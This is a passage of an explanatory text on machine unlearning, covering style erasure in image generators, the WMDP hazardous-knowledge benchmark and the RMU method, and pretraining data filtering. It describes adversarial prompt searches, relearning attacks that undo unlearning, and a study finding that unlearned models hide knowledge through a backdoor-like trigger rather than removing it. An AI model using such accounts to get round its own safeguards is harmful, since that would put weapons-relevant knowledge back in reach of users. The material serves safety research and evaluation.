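ESD removed nearly everything in the style and most pictures of the subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because ESD receives a single prompt, which cannot specify where the target ends. "Dogs in Van Gogh style" contains two concepts, and the formula doesn't indicate that only their combination should be removed. The scoring has a similar defect, because it counts the pair as forgotten only if the picture shows neither the subject nor the style. A model that produces a plain picture of a dog therefore fails,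 though many people would consider that ideal.

The damage to a model also accumulates as more styles are removed. When Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another, ESD's average score for keeping everything else fell from 77% after the first removal to 13% after the sixth. The first style also partly returned, with its forgetting score falling from 100% to 75%. Kumari and colleagues believe every creator should be able to opt out of a model. Their own method still scored 61% on keeping everything else after six removals, but that score would soon fall if hundreds of artists opted out.

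### A model that never saw the style

Because UnlearnCanvas lists every picture in each style, researchers can train a reference model without a particular style. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* and prompted the reference models for Van Gogh pictures. Across different training runs, the models produced a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. ESD and EDiff scored 100% and 98% on forgetting in this comparison, but their pictures varied in style or had hardly any style.

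A style classifier can't detect this difference, since it only checks that the old style is absent. Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which compares the unlearned model u with the reference r:

FADE = KL(r‖u) + KL(u‖r)

The first term is large when the unlearned model gives low probability to pictures that the reference model generates, and the second is large in the reverse case. Computing exact probabilities for a diffusion model takes too much computation, so they estimate the probabilities from how well each model predicts added noise. In their tests on text and images, many methods produced models that were further from the reference than the original model was.

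This result is strong evidence against ESD if the aim is to match a model that never saw the data. It matters less to an artist who only wants the imitations to stop, because a blank style serves that purpose as well as a brown and blue one. The reference models may also have seen the real paintings. If Cho and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, as UnlearnCanvas does, the training data lacked images made with Fotor's filter but probably included photographs of those paintings, and the waves might even come from the photographs.

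### Neighbouring painters

Real painters learn from each other, so their styles are harder to tell apart than Fotor's presets. Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, around such relationships. For example, it tests how erasing Van Gogh's style affects pictures in the similar styles of Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard. EraseBench scores the pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The table gives the share of pictures that CLIP matched to the intended artist, averaged over 15 artists.

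| Method | Erased artist | Erased artist, paraphrased | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |

An ideal method would have low figures in the first two columns and leave the third at 69%. ESD sharply reduced pictures in the erased artist's style when the prompt was direct, but paraphrases still worked about three-quarters as often as before. Recognisable pictures in the styles of neighbouring artists also fell by two-fifths. The erased phrase was therefore too narrow to cover other ways of describing the artist, yet wide enough to include neighbouring styles. Receler, which trains against hostile prompts, suppressed the artist most thoroughly but also did the most damage to the neighbours.

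Removing an artist's style harmed similar styles more than removing an object harmed similar objects. When the target was something like a cat, recognition of similar animals and objects fell from 85.0% to between 64.3% and 82.7%, depending on the method. In one of the paper's examples, a model made to forget Hieronymus Bosch's style imitated Albrecht Altdorfer's poorly. In another, removing Edgar Degas's style visibly changed the pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt.

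UCE did the least damage here, although it did some of the worst in UnlearnCanvas. Amara and colleagues gave it an empty prompt as its substitute, while UnlearnCanvas used the next name in the alphabet. The benchmarks also differ in their pictures, their judge and their version of Stable Diffusion, so the reversal can't be attributed to the substitute alone. But it suggests that a method's reputation can depend on a choice its inventors left to the user.

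One remedy is to list the neighbours in the retain set, but this can weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and told the model to keep tigers and panthers, images of those animals improved, though not to their original quality. Cats also began to reappear, and did so more as the retain set included more similar animals. The researchers showed this only for animals. If it also holds for painters, an operator who protects Cézanne, Bernard and Gauguin will recover some of Van Gogh as well, because the traits the four painters share must be either kept or erased.

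Erasing an artist's style can also damage a subject the artist often painted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that several methods for making a model forget Van Gogh also left it unable to draw stars. Together with Kumari and colleagues' finding, this means that erasing his name can leave *The Starry Night* in the model while removing stars from pictures unrelated to him.

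Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, builds a list of things to protect. It takes pictures of the target and finds the words that CLIP associates with them most often. It sorts these words into groups, discards the groups closest to and furthest from the target in meaning, prunes what is left, and trains the model to keep its old responses to the remaining words. For Van Gogh, the aim is to remove "Vincent" while keeping "stars". Human judges counted many more stars in the resulting pictures than in those from earlier methods. But the method uses distance in CLIP's vocabulary to separate what belongs to Van Gogh from what doesn't, and no setting of that distance is neutral. Sunflowers, for example, are a harmless subject, but they are also among the first things many people would mention when describing his work.

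### Who decides where a style ends

Newer tests check whether erasure holds when the prompt is worded differently. *EMMA* (2025) tried five erasure methods across five domains and found that erased concepts often came back when a prompt described them indirectly. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), evaluations increasingly cover paraphrases, near neighbours and combinations of concepts. Some also attack the model without words, by searching for an artificial input that makes it reproduce a few sample pictures. All these tests depend on judges, who disagree about whether a style is present.

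CLIP is a doubtful choice for measuring style because it is "largely blind" to fine texture such as Van Gogh's brushwork, according to *EGLOCE* (2026). A method can therefore reduce the CLIP score without any change that a person would notice. This also makes EraseBench's figures for artists less reliable, since they may partly reflect subject matter rather than style. *EGLOCE* uses ChatGPT 5.1 to identify the style, and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses GPT-5. These models presumably detect more than CLIP, but nobody has written down the standard they apply, and a company could change its results by switching to a different judge model, without changing the generator.

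There is also little evidence that automatic ratings of style agree closely with human ones. *StyleJudge* (2026) presents a model trained to rate how well a picture reproduces a given style. The correlation between its ratings and human ratings was only 0.29 for styles it had trained on and 0.38 for two new ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and CLIP did worse.

Viewers' judgments of style depend on the question they are asked. In *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), 30 people studied sample works and then assigned each generated picture to Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Andy Warhol or Caravaggio. Someone who sees a field in thick, bright strokes will probably choose Van Gogh, because the other four painted so differently. If the list had included Bernard and Gauguin, the same person might well have hesitated. Gandikota and colleagues showed viewers work by similar artists, and the viewers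 gave it ratings close to those for the real artist's work. A five-way choice among very different painters therefore counts more pictures as being in an artist's style than a comparison with similar artists does.

Most of these methods identify a style only by the artist's name, without the artist's judgment of what belongs to it. A name covers both early and late work, and it can't separate what a painter invented from what the painter learned from a teacher. Artists also have an interest in defining their style broadly, which conflicts with the interests of colleagues who work in a similar manner. Some removals changed the pictures generated under Cassatt's and Altdorfer's names, and neither painter would have had a say in them.

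American copyright law does not protect a style as such. A painter can object to a picture that is substantially similar to one of their works, but not to a stranger's new scenes in the same style. Copyright law therefore doesn't define where a style begins and ends. A company that agrees to remove an artist's style is doing more than copyright requires, and must settle with the artist what the promise covers.

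A single work, which is what copyright law protects, is much easier to specify and to test than a style. Stable Diffusion had memorized a picture whose caption names Van Gogh's café terrace. Given that caption, it produced a near-copy 56.5% of the time, according to a program that detects copied images. After Kumari and colleagues trained it to draw variations instead, the figure was 1.5%. The principle they state also concerns works, since it gives creators a right to withdraw any image they have made. Erasing an artist's name goes beyond that right by suppressing pictures the artist never made, but it also falls short because the influence of the artist's own pictures remains in the model.

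Deleting those works and retraining would follow the principle more closely, but the model might still learn the style from other people's imitations. Triantafillou and colleagues list artistic styles among the targets that call for concept unlearning. But someone would first have to decide whether a student's imitation, or a poster that borrows only the colours, counts as an example of the style.

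Musicians' dispute with AI companies is still mostly about songs rather than style. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports a warning from Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy that a contract to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. A contract to remove a musical style would also have to name the listener or classifier used to judge whether the style is gone.

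## Dangerous knowledge represented by an exam

A painter who wants a model to forget a style can send the company every picture that shows it, but a government that wants a model to forget how to make a biological weapon can't safely send a complete and accurate forget set, because it would be a manual for making the weapon. An accurate test of the forgetting would be nearly as dangerous. Researchers therefore use a deliberately inexact proxy. It has to be close enough to the dangerous knowledge that forgetting it makes a model less useful to an attacker, and harmless enough to publish.

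Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote such a proxy, a multiple-choice exam, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). AI companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, but the tests were private and covered only a few routes to an attack, so outside researchers couldn't use them to develop a remedy. The main safeguard was to train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get round a refusal with a carefully worded prompt. Li and colleagues hoped that a model without the knowledge would be safe even then, because it would have nothing dangerous to reveal.

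### Three levels of hazard

The design of the exam starts from a division of knowledge into three levels.

| Level | Biology | Computer security | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | "Mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" | "Ransomware is a type of malware" | The model keeps it |
| Knowledge in the exam | Expert-level virology | Skills that lead up to finding weaknesses in software | The model forgets it |
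| The hazard itself | A "cookbook for smallpox" | The ability to attack power grids | The model loses it as a consequence |

The exam leaves out the hazardous knowledge itself. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazard, because Li and colleagues expect a model that forgets this surrounding expert knowledge to lose the hazardous knowledge too.

A precursor is knowledge that comes earlier on the path to something dangerous. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, for example, precedes the development of new viruses, so a model that has forgotten the research should also have forgotten much of what depends on it. A neighbour is knowledge that is similar to the sensitive material but permissible. Some topics in chemistry include both harmless and highly sensitive questions, and the experts wrote questions close to the sensitive ones. A component is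 one part of something dangerous, such as a cyberweapon's payload, its trigger or its way of infecting a target. A model that doesn't understand these parts can't explain how to combine them. Li and colleagues chose components that mainly attackers use, because defenders need many of the others.

These relations don't support the plan equally well. A model that forgets a component required by every version of a weapon can't supply the whole design, though a user might already have the missing part. Forgetting a precursor blocks one path but may leave others open. Neighbours give the weakest support. A model can know a dangerous chemical synthesis without knowing a harmless one like it, so forgetting the harmless one helps only if the algorithm generalises from it to the dangerous one.

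### Writing the questions

The exam has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. They cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 each. Other sources give a different total because the launch post, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes an initial release of 4,157 questions. A revision in April 2024 reduced the number and changed the unlearning method, and the version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at the ICML conference has the smaller total. Scores from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

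Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They described how an attacker might proceed, then asked what the attacker would need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from planning an attack through designing, building and testing an agent. In computer security, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking into it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive to publish, and the project dropped them immediately. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped check that publication complied with American export controls.

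These precautions make the exam safe to publish, but they also leave deliberate gaps. For example, the questions about releasing a pathogen come from past weapons and attacks, because Li and colleagues decided not to add anything more. The exam covers this subject less thoroughly because it is dangerous, so its coverage can't show where the danger lies.

The number of questions on each topic also matters, because every question counts equally towards the score. About 62% of the cybersecurity questions are about finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, while only 20 of the 1,987 are about gathering information about a target. Li and colleagues gave the larger topic the most questions because it is often the hardest part of an attack. But many of the questions on it test whether a model can interpret program code or network traffic, which security staff do every day to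 protect their own systems.

A common objection is that lack of knowledge isn't what stops most people from making a biological weapon, because they would also need equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove those obstacles, that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome them, and that knowledge adds to the risk even while the obstacles remain. This is a fair defence of testing for knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much the risk falls when a model's score drops by 30 points.

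### A second proxy, made of documents

The exam can measure forgetting, but Li and colleagues collected separate documents for the forget set. These documents were a proxy for the exam, which was itself a proxy for the hazard. Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge from limited samples, which is concept unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense. If the algorithm had trained on the exam questions, a low score might have meant only that the model had lost those answers.

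The biosecurity documents are research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and include the papers that the experts used to write the questions. The cybersecurity documents come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers found them with search terms such as "network sniffing" and "fuzzing tutorial" (fuzzing means feeding a program unusual input to see whether it fails). Mixtral, a language model, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much detailed technical content about offensive hacking it contained, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 9. A passage had to contain enough procedure or code for a reader to carry out an attack, so a textbook that only discussed attacks did not qualify.

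This left much of the decision about what counts as offensive security to a language model. Mixtral was also one of the models from which Li and colleagues later tried to remove the knowledge. Someone or something that understands the subject has to identify what to remove, just as a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him. Other researchers have since used language models to write the forget documents.

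The link between the biosecurity papers and the questions also makes the exam an easier test of generalisation than it appears. If an expert wrote a question from a paper in the forget set, a wrong answer after unlearning shows that the effect carried over from that paper to a question about it, but not that the model has forgotten a second paper on the same topic that nobody collected. A fairer test would divide the papers into two groups before anyone wrote a question, then use one group for unlearning and the other for the exam.

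Li and colleagues also assembled retain sets for the neighbouring subjects but didn't use them in the end. For biology, they sampled papers from across the field, leaving out the forget papers and any that matched keywords from the exam's topics. For computing, they searched GitHub for subjects such as databases and operating systems. But their algorithm worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. When the two contained similar material, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which contained very little that would help preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

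### From CUT to RMU

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Li and colleagues' algorithm changes these activations without using the words that the model outputs.

The first version, CUT, pushed the activations for hazardous text in a direction meant to make the model respond like a novice. Further experiments showed that the method worked because it made the activations much larger, and that a random direction worked about as well. The revised version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), therefore uses a random direction.

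Let h_old(t) be the original model's activations for token t at a chosen layer, and h_new(t) the activations of the model in training. The algorithm draws a random direction u with length 1, keeps it fixed, and multiplies it by a large number c. It then minimizes

forget loss = average over tokens in the forget set of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens in the retain set of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

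total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss moves the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same distant point. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text close to their original values, and α sets how strictly it does so.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a layer produces only two activations per token, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 300, so the distant point is (180, 240). A token in a virology paper has activations of (2, −1). Its squared distance from the point is 178² + 241², or 89,765, so moving it closer can reduce the loss a great deal. A token in a Wikipedia article drifts from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.4), a squared distance of only 0.05. Multiplying by an α of 350 raises this to 17.5, which makes small changes in the activations for ordinary text large enough to matter.

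In the real runs, c was 300 and α was 350 for the model Yi-34B, while c was 6.5 and α was 1,200 for the smaller Zephyr-7B. The algorithm computed the loss at one fairly early layer and adjusted weights only in that layer and the two before it. Later layers then received activations far outside their usual range and could extract little useful information from them. After about 200 steps on Yi, the activations for hazardous documents had grown very large, while those for the unused collections of general biology and computing text stayed close to their original size.

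The algorithm trains the early layers to respond in one way to text that resembles the forget set and in another way to everything else, so the altered model must still be able to recognise the subject. The formula doesn't refer to any facts about viruses or software, and the vector u is random, so it contains no information about them either. The algorithm also never identifies where the model stores a particular fact.

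### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three chat models that anyone can download. They tested the models on the new exam, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation out of ten. The other scores in the table are percentages, and guessing would earn 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before / after | Yi-34B, before / after | Mixtral, before / after |
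|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 / 31.2 | 75.3 / 30.7 | 74.8 / 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 / 28.2 | 49.7 / 29.0 | 52.0 / 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 / 45.8 | 58.6 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 70.6 | 68.2 / 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 / 63.2 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 82.6 / 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 / 25.9 | 57.2 / 22.3 | 50.0 / 34.3 |
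| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 / 49.0 | 63.0 / 57.0 | 64.0 / 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 / 45.0 | 84.0 / 46.0 | 80.0 / 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 / 7.10 | 7.65 / 7.59 | 8.30 / 8.17 |

RMU did better than Scrub and SSD, the methods from the image experiments. Scrub left Zephyr's biosecurity score at 43.8%, lowered its MMLU score by 7 points and reduced its MT-Bench score to 1.43. SSD left the biosecurity score at 50.2% and lowered the MMLU score by 17 points. Li and colleagues suggest that Scrub may have failed partly because it needs most of the relevant training examples, as Goel and colleagues had found with corrupted pictures.

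But RMU severely damaged knowledge close to the target. Yi's virology score fell from 57% to below chance, and its computer security score fell by 38 points. The average over all MMLU subjects fell by only two points, because these two subjects contribute little to it. Someone who saw only the average would think RMU had left general knowledge nearly intact.

To correct for guessing, we can assume that a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, which gives an expected score of k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 75.3% corresponds to a k of 67%, and 30.7% to about 8%. By this rough measure, Yi lost most of the hazardous biology in the exam and all of the ordinary virology. Zephyr is similar, with about 8% of the exam's biology left and 1% of the virology. For these two models, RMU suppressed a legitimate subject more completely than the material it targeted.

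Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method "unlearns too much", and they attribute the damage to the retain set. Its Wikipedia articles didn't show the algorithm where hazardous biology ended and the rest of virology began. The researchers urge others to develop methods that can use the subject-specific collections. Those collections would partly show where that boundary lies, but the biology collection would still leave out any paper that matched a keyword from the exam. A basic paper on viral genetics might contain such a keyword and so be absent from both sets.

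The damage was smaller for a subject more separate from the others. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used textbooks to make a model forget physics, which they chose partly because it was relatively separate from the other subjects. The model's scores in high school and college physics dropped sharply, but its scores in mathematics and on MMLU as a whole changed little. Hazardous virology is not separate from the rest of virology in this way, since the experts selected material for being one step away from the hazard, and that material is also one step away from ordinary teaching.

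They never tried to remove chemistry. They considered the exam's chemistry questions useful for measuring a model's knowledge, but were unsure whether unlearning chemistry would be worth the loss of general ability.

### What a low score means

Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't infer from a high score that a model could help, because it may know the individual facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. That reservation applies less to current models, which reason better than those of early 2024. Better reasoning also makes a low score less reassuring, since a model may be able to work out something it doesn't remember.

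An unaltered model usually fails a question because it doesn't know the answer. A wrong answer from an unlearned model is weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because researchers developed the unlearning method with the exam as their measure of success. The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest as its answer. Anything that breaks the connection between the model's knowledge and the right letter will therefore lower the exam result, even if the knowledge remains.

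Bogen and colleagues describe why researchers accept the limits of a multiple-choice exam. A model can answer an open question in many ways, and nobody has a reliable method for judging all of them, whereas a choice between four letters is easy to mark. Restricting the answers makes results comparable, but the exam tests only one narrow form of output, while the worry about weapons is about what a model might write at length.

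Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr privately on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withdrawn during the reviews as too sensitive. Zephyr scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is the best support for the claim that publishable questions can represent more dangerous ones. But the private questions had the same format and were written through the same process, so a method that only disrupted how the model chose answer letters could have lowered both scores. There was also no equivalent set for cybersecurity.

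They also looked for the knowledge inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on half the questions to pick the right answer from a model's activations. On the other half, it did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. But RMU floods the activations with a large random signal from an early layer onwards, so a classifier that reads them could fail even if the weights in later layers still encode the facts.

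In a third test, a program searched for strings of text that would make Yi answer a harmful question. It succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of resilience, and it's encouraging for a company worried about manipulative prompts. But they tried only one question from each field. A model whose internal processing has broken down on the subject would also be expected to produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show whether the knowledge is missing or just inaccessible.

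Even without these tests, RMU's design gives reason to doubt that it removes knowledge. It changes weights in only three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers are still there. Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also found that it couldn't stop a model from relearning the cybersecurity material. They consider relearning outside their main concern, which is a company that keeps its weights private and can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users. Relearning matters much more for a model that anyone can download, as all three of their test models were.

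### Marking the whole answer

Shone and Dunlap (2026) returned to this question with better tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic. They examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, to find out how each family of methods lowers the score and whether the facts remain in the model. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

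Part of their evidence comes from marking the same exam differently, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of the four answers instead of to their letters. Suppose a harmless question asks the model to complete "Ransomware is a type of" with "browser", "malware", "keyboard" or "firewall". An unlearned model might assign a slightly higher probability to the letter A than to the other letters, and so get the question wrong. If it still assigns a far higher probability to "malware" than to the other three words, it has presumably kept the fact.

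凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to 25% by the usual method. When the researchers compared full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low score means a model lacks the knowledge. Guessing would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, but these models did so more than half the time. Some of the difference could come from clues in the wording, since a well-written right answer may sound more plausible than the wrong ones. Testing a model whose developers had filtered the subject out of its training data would show how much such clues can raise the score on full answers. Still, the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole result,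 and the researchers' examination of the models' internal workings also suggests that the knowledge remains.

That examination also suggests how the hiding works. Shone and Dunlap say that the methods whose effects generalise resemble backdoors. In the corrupted image classifiers, a white patch made the model call any picture an airplane. Here, text about cybersecurity seems to act as the trigger, disrupting how the model processes whatever follows. This fits RMU's formula, and RMU's predecessor, CUT, was among the methods tested. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam were of this kind. With gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, the right answer apparently forms partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it.

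The nine remaining models may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form that this kind of marking can't detect. The number of models also isn't the number of failed methods, because one method can produce several models. And picking the right answer from four options is much easier than writing working instructions. Suppression, where a model still contains the facts but reliably fails to produce dangerous text, may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private. A developer who publishes the weights needs the knowledge removed, and these results suggest that most of the tested methods don't do that.

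### School chemistry and the user's own knowledge

Even a model that had forgotten everything in the exam might still work out something dangerous from harmless texts, and no choice of documents can solve this problem. Bogen and colleagues give the example of knowing how to make a toxic molecule, which a model may pick up from patterns across many such texts. School chemistry, for instance, explains why some substances react and how to separate the products, and those principles apply equally to medicines and poisons. Removing enough chemistry to rule out the poisons would make the model useless for homework, and probably for much of medicine.

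The component strategy assumes that a model missing one part of a dangerous process can't help someone complete the whole, but the user can supply that part. Someone who already understands most of the process might need only one ordinary fact, and a question about that fact would look the same as a student's. As with the pictures of Mickey Mouse, unlearning can't control what people do with the answers. A user can also paste a document into the prompt, which may cause the "ununlearning" that Shumailov and colleagues described.

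Li and colleagues accept that much of this knowledge has legitimate uses, and they warn that removing knowledge of computer security could harm defenders as much as attackers. They therefore present unlearning as one part of a system that offers two versions of the model. Ordinary users would get the unlearned version, while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, could use the original under strict conditions. The company would verify applicants' identities and intentions, much as banks check new customers.

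Keeping a complete model for specialists is a good reply to the complaint that unlearning would deprive them of a useful tool. It also makes a broad forget set easier to defend, since the people who most need the lost material can still get it. But it makes no difference to a user who needs only one harmless fact, because both versions of the model would provide it. It wouldn't work for models that anyone can download, and it requires the company to guard a model that still has the dangerous knowledge.

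Approval would also help only those who apply for it. A research laboratory could document its need for virology, but a nursing student who wants to understand how a flu vaccine works would probably never think to ask. That student would get the public version, which in Yi's case does no better than guessing on an ordinary virology exam.

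## Dangerous topics filtered out before training

Engineers can also keep a subject out of a model by removing documents about it before training, so the model has nothing to unlearn. To do this, they need a rule for deciding which documents to remove, and that rule becomes the working definition of the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a rule for the biology in WMDP, a multiple-choice exam used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and trained language models from scratch on the remaining text. They aimed for a low score on the exam and did not try to decide which biology is acceptable.

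### A list of terms, then a classifier

The main training collection held 409,935,485 web documents. A second, smaller collection, richer in scientific papers, served for the last stage of training.

The filter starts with a list of terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the biology papers that Li and colleagues had gathered as a forget set. It then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues also kept a term only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences when compared with general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data, and about 92% of the main collection stayed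 in on this basis.

A classifier can then examine the documents the list has flagged. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a passage contains forbidden knowledge. If any part of a document scores above a chosen threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

ModernBERT learned from 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them forbidden. The most reliable labels came from Li and colleagues' collections, with the forget papers as forbidden and the general biology papers as acceptable. Since few web pages read like scientific papers, a Llama model rewrote some of the papers as lectures, articles and exams. A different model, Llama 3.3, labelled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged. Its instructions told it to treat borderline texts as forbidden and to lean towards forbidding technical text about COVID. O'Brien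 and colleagues published these instructions but, as a precaution, blacked out the description of the forbidden categories, which is the central part of the definition.

The forget papers and the exam questions come from the same source, so a low score is good evidence that the filter removed what the exam covers, but weaker evidence about dangerous biology that the experts left out.

O'Brien and colleagues compared several versions of the filter. The "strong" version used only the list and removed 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of the second. The "weak" version added the classifier for the second collection only, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. With the classifier, the filter still removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code.

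### What the filtered models knew

The models have 6.9 billion weights. Random guessing would score 25% in the first three columns of the table. The last column is the average score on MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP biology, choosing a letter | WMDP biology, full answers | MMLU | Four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
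| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both WMDP columns use only part of the exam. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the whole biology exam, and three other language models could answer 405 of its 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The first column leaves out those 405 questions. The second uses only questions that make sense without the options, and for these O'Brien and colleagues compared full answers, as Shone and Dunlap later did.

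On full answers, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models do about as well as guessing. These models had little of the relevant knowledge, and they apparently gained almost nothing from clues in the wording. Although the subjects and the selection of questions differ, such clues, as opposed to surviving knowledge, now look unlikely to be the main reason Shone and Dunlap's unlearned models chose the right full answers.

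For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, which resembles RMU, trains a finished model until its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering when the models chose an answer by letter and slightly worse when they were tested on full answers.

The two methods differed much more after further training. Earlier safeguards of this kind typically fail within a few hundred steps of training on the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the forget papers. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' exam scores. One would expect this pattern if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the weights still contain, while filtering keeps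 most of that knowledge from entering the weights.

It is less clear how much harmless biology the filtered models lost. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary knowledge with two groups of MMLU questions, one on high school and college biology and one on subjects outside biology. They left virology out of both groups because it overlaps with the exam. RMU did the most damage to virology, so these questions can't show whether filtering preserves harmless knowledge of that subject.

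### Whose concept the model lacks

If F is the set of documents that the filter removes, the filtered model is A(D∖F), the retrained reference for F, except for some extra text added to keep the amount of training equal. The reference for a whole concept is A(D∖S_full), which is the same model only if F contains exactly the documents that express the concept. Under the strong filter, F is the set of documents that contain at least two of 6,178 terms, and this set doesn't correspond to a concept that anyone would ask a model to forget.

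Even so, researchers usually don't have a real model trained without most of a subject, and O'Brien and colleagues offer theirs for testing unlearning algorithms. Filtering also has the advantage of producing a list of documents that people can read and argue about, even though the classifier, like an unlearning algorithm, generalises from examples to the rest of the concept. Outsiders can't do that here because O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution. The researchers also didn't measure the filter's error rates on the real collection, because they would have had to label too many documents.

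### Four hundred million documents

A hypothetical example shows why those error rates matter. Suppose a collection has 400 million documents, and 2 million of them (0.5%) are in scope. A filter catches 95% of those 2 million and wrongly flags 2% of the other 398 million.

The filter then correctly removes 1.9 million documents, or 95% of the 2 million in scope, and misses 100,000. It also wrongly removes 7.96 million, or 2% of the 398 million out of scope. Only 19% of the removed documents are in scope, even though both error rates sound low. On a test set with equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope documents, the figure would be 98%. Because out-of-scope documents far outnumber in-scope ones in the full collection, a filter for a rare subject can look excellent in testing and still remove mostly innocent text.

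Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented rates for a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | In scope, caught | Others, wrongly flagged | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 1.6 million | 0.8 million | 400,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 1.9 million | 7.96 million | 100,000 |
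| Low | 99% | 8% | 1.98 million | 31.84 million | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about 24 out-of-scope documents for each additional in-scope one, and lowering it from middle to low removes about 300. The right threshold depends on the developer's plans for the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights might accept the low threshold, while one who sells a research assistant to biologists would probably prefer the high one.

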